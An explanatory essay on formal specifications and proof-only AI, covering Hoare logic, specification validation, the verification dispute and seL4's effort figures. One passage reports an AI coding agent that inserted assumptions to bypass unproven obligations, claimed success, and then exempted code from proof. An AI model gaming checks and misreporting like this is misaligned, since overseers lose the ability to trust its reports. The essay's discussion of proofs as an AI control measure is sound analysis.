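# Proof-only AI and the writing of formal specifications

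## What a proof of correctness shows and what a specification adds

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as intended on every input it could receive. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tries, but a proof can cover them all because it is based on the program's text and the rules of the programming language, not on particular runs. "Behaves as intended" is too inexact to prove, so a proof needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what a system must do, precise enough for a proof to be checked against it.

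### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification for a single piece of code usually has a precondition, which must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must be true once it has finished. Computer scientists write this as {P} C {Q}, meaning that if P holds and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the idea in 1969, with the braces in a different place, as P {Q} R, and gave a few rules for deriving such statements from the program text. The rule for an assignment such as r := r − y is substitution, so whatever is to be true of r afterwards must be true of r − y beforehand.

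Hoare's worked example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as y is no greater than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes from 0 to 3. The postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y × q. The proof uses an invariant, a property that holds before and after every pass of the loop. The equation x = r + y × q is true at the start, when r is x and q is 0, and each pass preserves it because r falls by y and y × q rises by y. When the loop stops, r is less than y, so both parts of the postcondition hold.

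The precondition in this example is "true", so the theorem covers every pair of non-negative integers, including those where y = 0. In those cases the program loops forever, because it keeps subtracting zero from r. The theorem still holds because {P} C {Q} applies only to runs that finish, a limit Hoare pointed out. Guaranteeing an answer every time requires adding y > 0 to the precondition and also proving that the program terminates.

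Proofs about real software can run to many thousands of lines, so verification engineers write them in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. The user enters definitions, a theorem stated in terms of them, and a proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by the rules of the logic and rejects the proof if one does not, regardless of who or what wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because, if the model hallucinates, the checker rejects the result and the model has to try again. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, agrees, except that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the theorem statement or in the definitions it depends on.

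### A specification for sorting

A first attempt at a postcondition for a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order might require only that no number in the output be larger than one that comes after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification on every input, because the empty list has no two numbers to compare. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 meets it too. A proof assistant would be right to accept the very short proof for the empty-list program. The fault is in the specification, which is too loose and allows behaviour nobody intended.

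To fix this, the specification can also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, meaning that every number occurs as often in the output as in the input. This rules out the empty list unless the input is empty. The new condition would also be too weak on its own, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for each input, because a collection of whole numbers has only one ascending arrangement.

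It is easy to make a specification too strict, so that it rejects behaviour people intended. If the author writes "smaller than" instead of "no larger than", no program can meet the specification on the input 2, 2, which has no strictly ascending arrangement. The mistake can also be in a definition that the theorem uses. If the definition of "in order" stops one position short of the end of the list, the last number can be out of place even though the theorem still reads well.

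Even the correct specification leaves out speed. A program could satisfy it by trying one arrangement after another until it finds an ordered one, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements. Whether this matters depends on what the routine is for.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers use "verification" to mean establishing that a system meets its specification, and "validation" to mean establishing that the specification is the right one. The empty-list program passes verification, and only validation could have exposed the problem.

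With sorting, most people spot the missing condition as soon as they see the empty list, but other cases have no such obvious answer. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that appears more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Each reading has its own exact postcondition, and a program can provably satisfy either. Lahiri concludes that only the user who wanted the specification can judge whether it is correct.

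A recent case shows that software can pass verification and still fail validation. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada built for formal analysis, and revised it until the SPARK prover accepted it. The prover discharged 49,280 separate proof obligations. One component implemented SSH, the standard protocol for secure remote login, in which both sides compute their encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of the items. The prover still discharged every obligation for the component, and the opening exchange with another machine appeared to work because that stage did not depend on the order. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

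The proofs for this component covered only the absence of run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow or reading outside an array. The published standard gave the order of the four items, but nobody had written that order as a property to prove. If someone had, the prover would have caught the swap, unless that person had misread the standard in the same way. More generally, *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) warns that a machine-checked proof of a narrower property than the one requested is worthless, even though it passes every check.

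### The machine and the surroundings

A proof about a program needs a formal description of the intended behaviour and also a machine model, which formally describes the processor, programming language or runtime on which the code is assumed to run. Hoare's paper illustrates this with a toy computer whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. On one design, 3 + 1 has no result and the program never completes. On another, the answer stays at the largest number, 3, and on a third it wraps round to 0. The basic laws of arithmetic that Hoare listed hold on all three designs, so a proof that uses only those laws applies to all of them, but a proof that depends on wrapping round does not apply to a machine where the answer stays at 3.

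The surroundings need describing as well, because a system's purpose usually lies outside the computer. Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* defines a requirement as a desired relationship among things in the environment, and a specification as machine behaviour sufficient to bring it about. Easterbrook's *What are requirements?* (2004) gives the example of a door lock. The requirement is that only authorised people enter a building. A computer can't sense whether someone is authorised, but it can sense typing, so the specification is that the door unlocks when someone enters a valid password. To conclude that this specification satisfies the requirement, we must also assume that authorised people will remember their passwords and keep them to themselves. This is an environment assumption, a statement about what users, sensors, networks or physical surroundings will do, which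 becomes formal once someone writes it as a formula. It may hold in an office, but it is false in a care home where residents share passwords because they can't remember them. There, the lock fails at its purpose even though the software still meets its specification.

Easterbrook counts two tasks as verification. One is to show that the program, running on a particular computer, satisfies the specification. The other is to show that the specification, together with the assumptions about the surroundings, ensures that the requirement is met. Once everything involved is written as formulas, both tasks are deductions that a prover could in principle do. Validation means finding out whether the stated requirements and assumptions are the relevant ones, which for the lock requires learning about the people who will use the door.

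A full correctness theorem is therefore a conditional. If the machine behaves as the machine model describes, and the surroundings behave as the environment assumptions describe, then the specification allows every run of the program. The proof establishes this conditional but not its premises. When the specification is itself a more abstract description of the system, computer scientists call the relation between the program and the specification refinement.

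The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold of the running system but has not itself been proved correct. Klein writes in *Correct OS kernel?* that for the seL4 operating-system kernel this included the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. He remarks that "each proof has to stop somewhere". Engineers can shrink the base by proving more, for instance by verifying the compiler, but then they need a formal description of whatever lies beneath the part they verify. Hoare expected the process to end at the reliability of the electronics.

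### Proof-only AI

A proof-only AI takes formal statements and returns proofs or counterexamples. It is neither trained on nor given other knowledge of the world. If a user gave it the repaired sorting specification and a program that sorts correctly but drops repeated numbers, it would return a counterexample, such as the list 2, 2, without knowing what the numbers stood for. The agents in Philipp's project, by contrast, ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are general language models trained on a great deal of human writing.

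People find proof-only AI attractive partly because its output is so easy to check. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes mathematical proof as the main tool for controlling very capable AI. It argues that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and that cheap and reliable hardware can check a proof whatever the aims of the AI that produced it. A proof checker's kernel applies the same rules however much the model that wrote the proof has read. But the AI must not be able to change what has to be proved. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not prove some obligations inserted commands telling the prover to assume them, and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began marking stretches of code as exempt from proof. An AI that receives a fixed statement and may return only a proof or a counterexample cannot do either.

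The other motive is that a system might be safer if it knows little. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue this about knowledge of people in particular. A system that models its reviewers may produce work that looks good to them but isn't, so their approval is weaker evidence. A good psychological model of people also makes it much easier for the system to manipulate them or hide its activities. And if the system has a bug, the very worst outcomes seem more likely when it knows about human preferences, because the bug could cause it to act on that knowledge. For proofs, the worry about reviewers has little force, because the kernel checks them and has no psychology to exploit. The points about manipulation and bugs are more relevant, since they concern what a system might do besides its assigned task. A proof-only AI also goes further than Kumar and Garrabrant asked,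 because it leaves out physics, computers and everything else as well as people.

They give theorem proving as an example of a task that does not depend on humans, but say it is not obvious how to put a theorem-proving system to good use. Somebody first has to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones, and they found it hard to see how to automate that step without modelling humans.

How serious the difficulty is depends on how much of verification is proof labour, the human work of finding and maintaining proofs once the statements to be proved exist, and how much is producing those statements and making sure they are the right ones. AI has advanced quickly at proof labour, and Donaldson dates a step change to the frontier models of late 2025. Kleppmann expects producing the right statements to become the main challenge, though he thinks writing a specification is far easier than writing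 a proof by hand. Donaldson has found specifications harder to write than some advocates of formal methods suggested, and Lahiri regards validating them as the central bottleneck. It is still an open question how much of the whole a system restricted to mathematics could take over, and how much of the remainder requires knowledge of the world that such a system would not have.

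## The argument that proof search cannot choose the specification

When Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that somebody has to turn a useful task into a well-specified one before a theorem prover can help, they were returning to a point that critics of program verification had raised in the 1970s. Applied to a proof-only AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A proof derives formulas from other formulas.
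2. Every program satisfies some specifications and violates others, so provability cannot show which specification is the right one.
3. Which formula describes a particular chip, or a particular user's wish, is a fact about the world.
4. A system confined to mathematics has no access to facts about the world.

If all four premises are true, a proof-only AI cannot choose the specification. They don't show that such an AI would be of little use, because they don't establish how hard it is for somebody else to choose it.

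The sorting example shows why provability cannot settle the choice. The program that returns its input unchanged provably meets the rearrangement condition and provably fails the ordering condition, but neither proof establishes which condition anyone wanted. Any program that always finishes also satisfies a very detailed specification that requires, for each input, exactly the output that program produces. A prover could therefore confirm that a payroll program meets such a specification even if the program underpays everyone.

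### Domain knowledge and the Warsaw accident

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers on software requirements, set out where facts about the world come in. Their paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997) contains a formula that Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, which describes how people want the world to be. S is the specification of the machine. K is domain knowledge, which is whatever is true of the surroundings regardless of the machine, including the environment assumptions. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from K and S together. In the door-lock example, the assumption about how people treat their passwords belongs to K.

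Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. That makes the specification, S, a natural place to hand the work to a proof-only AI. Everything before that point concerns the world, and in Zave's summary of Jackson's paper, the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

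K and R still depend on plain language even when they are written as formulas. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that takes its definitions from Zave and Jackson, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. If a formula contains the term "on the runway", somebody has to explain in words whether an aircraft with one wheel on the ground counts, and a prover will treat the term the same way whichever answer they give.

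Jackson's best-known example is an aircraft accident. On 14 September 1993, as Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, recounts, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, overran the runway and went over an earth bank. Two people died. Jackson's version concerns reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing and is dangerous in the air. It simplifies the real system, which also used the weight on the landing gear, and has these parts:

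- **R:** Reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- **S:** Reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- **K:** The sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

By S, reverse thrust is available exactly when there are pulses. By K, there are pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. R follows from this chain of equivalences, and any theorem prover could find the proof at once. But on a wet runway an aircraft can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water while its wheels hardly turn. The second half of K is then false. The machine follows S and withholds reverse thrust while the aircraft is moving on the runway, so R fails.

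A proof-only AI could be of some help here. If someone asked it to prove R from S without K, it would return a counterexample. One possible counterexample is an aircraft moving on the runway with no wheel pulses, as in the Warsaw case. Another is an aircraft in flight whose sensors are sending pulses. The AI could list both and work out the weakest assumption that excludes them, but it could not tell which of them ever happens, because that takes knowledge of tyres, water and sensors. If an engineer who has not thought about aquaplaning then adds K, both counterexamples disappear and the proof succeeds.

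Ladkin's paper rewrites the A320 flight crew manual's description of the brakes as formal diagrams, which helps to identify ambiguities and gaps. Formal work is good at exposing such faults in a text, but a description without them could still include a false assumption about the wheels.

### The dispute over program verification

The older dispute was about verification by people with the tools of the time, but it covered most of the same premises. It began when De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, retelling it and using it elsewhere. They thought verification was bound to fail because nobody would do this for the long, dull proofs that software needs. They considered fully automatic verifiers out of the question, and predicted that if somebody did build one,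 it would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program.

This part of their case is much weaker now that software checks proofs, because a proof can be accepted without anybody reading it, as in Philipp's project. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport had already complained in a 1979 reply that they contrasted sensible engineering with the most naive advocates of verification. The summary of his *Letter to the Editor* still credits them with "some excellent observations".

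De Millo and his co-authors also observed that a program is formal and the need for it is informal, so there must be a step from one to the other, and "the transition itself must necessarily be informal". This point does not depend on who reads proofs. They found it self-evident and were distressed to learn that it was controversial. They raised it as something that advocates of verification seemed to have forgotten, not as a reason to reject verification.

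They also thought the step was much longer for working software than for textbook algorithms. Their extreme case was the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications of real systems, they wrote, are often about as large as the systems themselves and change daily or hourly. According to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, what one wants to prove is clear for most mathematical statements, but for a program even stating it carefully is difficult.

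Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, considered what happens when a precise specification rests on a wrong picture of the world. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The radar signals were reflecting off the risen moon. The officers who assessed the threat dismissed it because tensions were not especially high, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, saw no reason to believe that a proof of correctness would have revealed the problem. A proof relates a program to a model, and he wrote that we have no theory of how models relate to the world.

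He also showed how a specification can miss its author's intention in plain arithmetic. Suppose a program must take a number C and find A and B such that A × B = C. If C is 14, the program can answer 1 and 14 and meet the specification, though the specification's author expected 2 and 7. If the author then forbids 1, the answer −1 and −14 still passes. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 fixes that, but then no program can meet the specification when C is 13, because 13 is prime. A proof-only AI could find this last fault, since it is a contradiction within mathematics, but it would have no grounds for rejecting 1 and 14.

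Physical objects are even harder to specify. Smith imagined ordering a refrigerator by specification: an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, at most 200 watts, half a cubic metre of space, and so on. The specification is too loose, because it allows a cold plastic bag or a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens. It is also too strict, because a good refrigerator violates it when somebody unplugs the refrigerator or runs a toaster inside. Human readers of a contract fill such gaps with common sense. Smith proposed that computer scientists call these proofs of "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", because they show only that two formal descriptions agree.

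His argument applies to people as well as machines, since all reasoning uses partial models. But people who act on a bad model often find out, provided they can sense the result and survive the mistake. A proof-only AI gets no such feedback, so its isolation deprives it of a way to discover false assumptions as well as the knowledge it would otherwise have started with.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in his 1988 article *Program verification*. He argued that deduction can establish the properties of algorithms because they are logical structures, but that only experience can show what a physical machine will do when it runs a program. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

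In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that it attacked a straw man, because people in the field had never promised absolute certainty about hardware. Fetzer replied that his target was Hoare's account of verification, and that he had not called verification useless, only denied that it could guarantee how a program performs. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, answered that physicists also prove theorems about models and then use them to make predictions about real things. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes verification makes testing unnecessary.

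I think the critics were right that Fetzer did not show that verification is pointless, because his reasoning would count equally against calculating the load on a bridge. But they concede the premise that matters here, because if verification resembles applied physics, then whether a formula describes a given chip is an empirical question.

The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), thought both sides were confusing models with the things modelled. A small correction to his article illustrates the confusion. Barwise had quoted Hoare as writing that one can in principle find all the consequences of executing a program by deduction from its text. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out that the quotation omitted Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical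 description of them. Deduction can do what Hoare wrote only if it starts from the mathematical description.

Barwise thought the gap was much wider for a program's surroundings than for the computer itself. Engineers understand computers well, and he rated the models used in program proofs as better than average for applied mathematics. But a good model of a user may have to include her beliefs about the program, her wishes and her skill with a mouse. Compared with that, he wrote, modelling the computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake". He attributed many faults in released programs to situations that nobody anticipated. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who had protested against Fetzer, later reached a similar view about safety. In a column quoted by egdaylight on a blog about the history of computing, she attributes "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements.

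### Specifications taken from code or from mathematics

One way to avoid choosing a specification is to infer it from an existing program, but the specification will then include the program's bugs. In Philipp's project, a specification inferred from the SSH component would have recorded the swapped order of the two items as intended, and the prover would have confirmed that the code was correct. De Millo and colleagues argued more generally that showing a program matches its specification has value only if people derived the two independently.

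They added that ordinary development destroys this independence, because programmers revise the program and the specification in light of each other. That seems too strict. Changing a specification does little harm if the person changing it goes back to what the users need, but it does harm if they weaken it merely to make a proof succeed.

In other cases, people want to keep the old program's behaviour. A company may want to replace a slow program with a faster one, or move it to another programming language, without its customers noticing. The specification is then that the new program gives the same outputs as the old one, and a proof-only AI could work from the two programs and the definitions of their languages. Years of use and repair have already fitted the old program to its surroundings. The new program would also reproduce the old one's remaining bugs, which may be acceptable, or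 even desirable if customers depend on them.

Other specifications don't describe physical surroundings. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objected to Smith that some systems have mathematics as their subject. Engineers can prove that an arithmetic chip performs the operations arithmetic requires, assuming the physical hardware behaves as specified. Smith had allowed much the same exception. Sorting and factoring are also mathematical subjects, although the trouble with 1 and 14 shows that somebody must still choose the right mathematical statement. That choice takes a few lines, some worked examples, and little knowledge beyond what the user wants computed.

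Ladkin would extend rigorous specification to systems with human operators by using conditionals, such as "if the crew follow their manual, the aircraft behaves in a certain way." Such a conditional can be as exact as any other formula, but investigators have to learn from crews whether they do follow the manual.

### Systems that have no specification

The argument so far assumes that a right specification exists and is hard to find. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), an article for his employer Galois, the verification researcher Mike Dodds disputes this for most software. He imagines aliens who will spare humanity only if it delivers a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. This would be absurdly expensive, but we know how to do it because people have verified a compiler before. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser, nobody would know what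 to prove, because nobody can state formally what a web browser is.

Dodds calls compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (small operating-system cores) "naturally formalizable". Their specifications use fairly simple mathematics and are easy to reason about. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and its environment. The people who build and use the system agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Dodds hypothesizes that once a good specification exists, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". Kleppmann likewise argues that verified software is rare because, for most systems, the bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs. Cheap proofs would remove that obstacle for a compiler, but a browser would still lack a specification.

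Dodds argues that most systems have many partial specifications that contradict each other. When he asks clients for a specification, one may produce two slides and another a 7,000-page document. If his team finds that the system departs from the specification, the client may answer that the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. Writing a formal specification with the client goes no better, because the client has never thought about many of the situations it has to cover.

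PDF looks much easier to specify than a browser, because it has a well-maintained published standard, many independent implementations and an enormous supply of examples. Dodds's colleagues at Galois spent several years trying to formalise it in SafeDocs, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. They built a new language, DaeDaLus, for the work and collaborated closely with the association that maintains the standard.

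The obstacle was how PDF readers treat faulty files. Users tend to blame the reader when a document won't open, so every reader repairs mistakes, but each does so slightly differently, and two readers can interpret the same faulty file in different ways. In a large collection of documents, some were clearly good and some clearly malicious, but the team could not classify the majority. The resulting specification matched neither what real readers do nor what the team thought they should do.

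This changes the premise that the right formula is a fact about the world. Whether wheels turn on a flooded runway is such a fact, and a system trained on engineering reports could know it. How PDF software should treat a malformed file may not be settled yet, because the people concerned have not agreed. More knowledge would help an AI lay out the options and predict who would object to each, but somebody would still have to decide. Dodds expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, we will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." Claude is a language model with broad knowledge of the world, so this part of the difficulty is not limited to proof-only AI.

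The kinds of software that are natural to formalize can change over time. In 1979 De Millo and his co-authors used compilers and operating systems as examples of software whose specifications fill volumes that nobody believes to be complete. Dodds's list of successes now includes compilers and microkernels, though microkernels are much smaller than whole operating systems. He attributes the change to half a century of work on how to write specifications, and hopes that better tools will make writing them easier for other kinds of software.

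### A division of labour

The premise that a system confined to mathematics has no access to facts about the world applies only to the AI, and even the AI has whatever facts its users put into the formulas they give it. The users have access to the world, so they can supply K, S and R and keep checking them afterwards. Klein told Paulson that developers still run tests on the verified parts of seL4, including some to confirm that its programming interface is what they intended.

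The argument therefore supports a division of labour in which people, or some other system with knowledge of the world, choose the statements and the proof-only AI proves or refutes them. It would show that such an AI is useless only if nobody could produce the statements, or if producing them took nearly all the effort. Dodds gives good reason to think that nobody can yet write complete specifications for browsers and most other everyday software, but people have already written them for compilers, microkernels and cryptographic libraries. Dodds notes that almost none of the components of this kind in use today are formally verified, even though security depends on them. A proof-only AI could therefore do a lot of useful work with existing specifications.

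## Specifications and proof effort in the seL4 kernel

Klein and his colleagues in Sydney finished verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel in July 2009 and published the effort that each stage took, which makes it possible to measure how the work divided between choosing statements and proving them. seL4 is a favourable case, since Dodds counts microkernels among the systems that are naturally formalizable. A browser would probably need a much larger share of specification work.

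### The kernel and its three layers

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, where one fault can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible and leaves file systems, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs. seL4 provides little more than threads (running programs), address spaces, message passing, and capabilities, which are tokens that give their holder specific rights over an object, such as a page of memory. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a version with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The kernel now runs in mass-produced electric cars and in national security systems, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026).

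The team described the kernel's behaviour at three levels of detail. The abstract specification describes the effect of every system call, but not how the kernel achieves it. It lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any thread that is ready, or idle. In the executable specification, the scheduler must search the queues from the highest priority down, and threads of equal priority take turns. The C code implements this method with pointers and tightly packed bits.

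The operating-system developers wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a program translated it into the Isabelle definitions that make up the executable specification. They could also run the prototype on a simulated processor and try out real programs on it.

Two refinement proofs connect the layers. The first shows that the abstract specification allows every behavior of the executable specification, and the second shows that the executable specification allows every behavior of the C code. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

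Each proof works by forward simulation. The team defined when a state of the detailed system corresponds to a state of the abstract one. They proved that whenever the two systems' states correspond and the detailed system takes a step, the abstract system can take a step after which their states correspond again. If the detailed scheduler picks the ready thread with the highest priority, the abstract scheduler can match it, because it may pick any ready thread. If the detailed scheduler could pick a thread that was still waiting for a message, no abstract step would match and the proof would fail.

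### Effort by stage

The table gives the figures that Klein and colleagues published in 2009, with effort counted as the time one person would have needed.

| Work | Effort | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell prototype | 2 years | 5,700 lines of Haskell |
| C code | 2 months | 8,700 lines of C |
| Abstract specification | 4 months | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
| Executable specification | 3 months, for the translator | 13,000 lines of Isabelle |
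| First refinement proof | 8 years | 110,000 lines of Isabelle |
| Second refinement proof | just under 3 years | 55,000 lines of Isabelle |
| Frameworks, tools and libraries | 9 years | included in a total of 200,000 lines |

The prototype and the C code together took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4. Those 11 person-years were nearly nineteen times the effort spent on the two formal specifications.

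Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives a slightly different total, 25 person-years, because it includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. About 12 of those person-years went into the kernel itself. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a 2025 post on his microkerneldude blog, Heiser, one of seL4's designers, objects to people quoting 20 person-years and 200,000 lines as the effort of verifying seL4. People wrote 165,000 of those lines, software generated some of the others, and other projects can reuse the libraries. In 2009 the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years, and Klein later estimated 8 to 10.

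UCLA Secure Unix, an older project, had a similar imbalance. Its team spent five person-years on a verified kernel in the late 1970s. Klein and colleagues report that the team finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs.

As specifications grow, proof may take up an even larger share of the effort. Heiser cites a 2015 study by Matichuk and colleagues, which found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement proved, so doubling the statement would roughly quadruple the proof. He warns that there are few data points for whole systems, and that they don't fit this pattern neatly. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has 95,000 lines of proof for a specification of 1,400 lines, less than a third the length of seL4's.

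### What the invariants took

Establishing invariants took more than six person-years, about 80% of the effort in the first refinement. Proving that the two specifications correspond took the remaining 20%.

The team proved over 150 invariants. Some would be familiar to any programmer, such as that no two objects in memory overlap, or that the backward links in a doubly linked list point to the right places. The hardest concern seL4's own algorithms, such as the one for deleting objects. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must make sure nothing in the block is still in use. Searching the whole system for references would be slow, so the kernel looks only at its record of which capabilities came from which others. If the capability for the block has no descendants, the kernel reuses the block.

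This quick check is safe only because of several invariants. Every object in use has a capability pointing to it somewhere in memory, and any capability for an object inside the block must descend from the block's own capability. So if the block's capability has no descendants, no object inside the block is in use. Another invariant, which concerns leftover references, is that if one object refers to another, the kernel can always find the first from the second. The team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves these invariants, including operations unrelated to deletion.

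I think invariants belong with proof labour rather than specification work, even though somebody has to think of them and state them formally. The abstract specification is right only if it describes the kernel people want, but an invariant is adequate if every operation preserves it and it helps to prove the refinement theorem. A prover can check both conditions, so a proof-only AI could look for invariants by trial and error without knowing what an operating system is for. Work on invariants was the largest single item in the seL4 proofs.

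### Specifications corrected by proof

Four months went into the abstract specification, but the first refinement proof still led to some 300 changes in it and 200 in the executable specification. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. The algorithmic bugs were mostly missing checks on user input, side effects that broke an invariant partway through an operation, and assumptions that were too strong. A surprising number of the bugs in the executable specification were typos, although the developers had tested it fairly well.

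The second proof mostly exposed faults in the C code. Student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had already found 16 defects, and verification found another 144. None involved a flawed algorithm, since the first proof had dealt with those, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller on the ARM chip returned the value 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active. Most of the code handled this correctly, but one line compared the value with NULL instead.

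The team changed the specifications again during the second proof, making 44 changes to simplify the proof and 34 to include implementation limits that users ought to know about, such as the largest permitted identifier for an address space.

When a refinement proof fails because two descriptions disagree, the failure doesn't show which of them is wrong. If the abstract specification requires an error message for a bad argument and the prototype continues without one, almost anyone would fix the prototype. With the address-space identifiers, the team changed the specification to match the code, which makes sense only if users can accept the limit. A proof-only AI could probably have found such disagreements much faster than people did, but somebody who knew what the kernel was for would still have had to decide how to resolve them. Klein and colleagues considered it essential that the proof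 engineers could rearrange code in discussion with the designers, who could predict how a change would affect performance.

The published figures don't separate this kind of work from proving, so some of the eight person-years for the first refinement went into specification. The executable specification took only three months because the translator had a finished Haskell prototype to work from. That prototype took two years, which included designing the kernel. If we count all of the prototype as specification, the total rises from seven person-months to about two and a half person-years. The seL4 proofs took 11 person-years, so the ratio of proof to specification effort falls from nineteen to one to about four to one.

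### The formal model of C

The nine person-years for frameworks and tools also include some specification work, because the team had to write a machine model for C. The model treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes. It defines how the machine stores each type of number, how it lays out compound data, and what happens when a program converts between pointer types. It also contains assumptions about the GCC compiler and the ARMv6 processor that go beyond the C standard.

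If the C model is wrong, the theorem is about a program that behaves differently from the one on the chip. An error in the translator for the Haskell prototype would be less serious. The executable specification would differ from the prototype, but the two proofs would still connect the C code to the abstract specification.

The team also restricted the kernel code to keep the model manageable. Its programmers could not use *goto* statements, call functions through pointers, or take the address of a local variable. Klein and colleagues describe the result as a compromise between convenience for the verifiers and "the hoops the kernel programmers were willing to jump through".

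*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports a later, automatic proof that the compiled machine code behaves as the C model requires. The proof took about two person-years to set up. It uncovered no compiler bugs, but it revealed several small mismatches between the team's version of C and the compiler's. None led to incorrect behaviour, though removing them took some effort. Even specialists, then, did not match the C model to the compiler in every detail at the first attempt.

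There is no published breakdown of the nine person-years, so how much of that effort went into the C model is unknown. According to Klein, most of the effort outside the kernel proof went into frameworks, tools, libraries, the memory model and the program that reads C into Isabelle. He also points out that the C model is not specific to seL4. Once validated, it can be reused for any program written in the same subset of C.

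### Definitions of security

Klein and his colleagues accepted that their correctness proof did not validate the abstract specification. But that specification is a third the size of the C code and much easier to reason about, so people can prove further properties of it that are closer to what users want. If refinement preserves one of these properties, it also holds for the C code, with no separate proof needed.

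One of these properties, integrity, means informally that a program cannot change anything it has no authority to change. To state this formally, the team had to define authority, and a list of each program's capabilities was not enough. When one thread sends a message to another that is waiting for it, the kernel marks the receiver as running, so the sender has changed the state of a thread for which it holds no capability. A definition that forbade this would rule out ordinary message passing.

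The team therefore defined a policy that groups threads and other objects under labels and records which of eight kinds of authority each label has over the others. Integrity then means that a kernel call changes only what the policy permits. Authority to write to a page of memory permits changes to that page, authority to read it permits none, and authority to send permits the kernel to wake a waiting receiver. Proving integrity, and that programs cannot gain authority beyond the policy, took 7.4 person-months. This figure includes work on the definitions, because the team developed them together with the proofs.

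Confidentiality was harder to define because a single run does not show whether secret information has reached a program. The definition therefore compares two runs. Their starting states match in everything that the program, and anything allowed to pass information to it, can observe, but may differ elsewhere. If the program can observe any difference between the runs afterwards, information has leaked.

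The abstract specification was too loose for proving confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to set a public variable to either 0 or 1. A kernel that sets it to 0 when a secret bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise, satisfies the specification but reveals the secret. Such open choices had been useful in the correctness proof because they kept the specification simple and left the programmers free to choose an implementation. For confidentiality, the team had to write a second version that removed every choice a program could observe, and then repair the correctness proofs to match. This took 18.5 person-months, nearly as much as the 20.4 for the confidentiality proofs.

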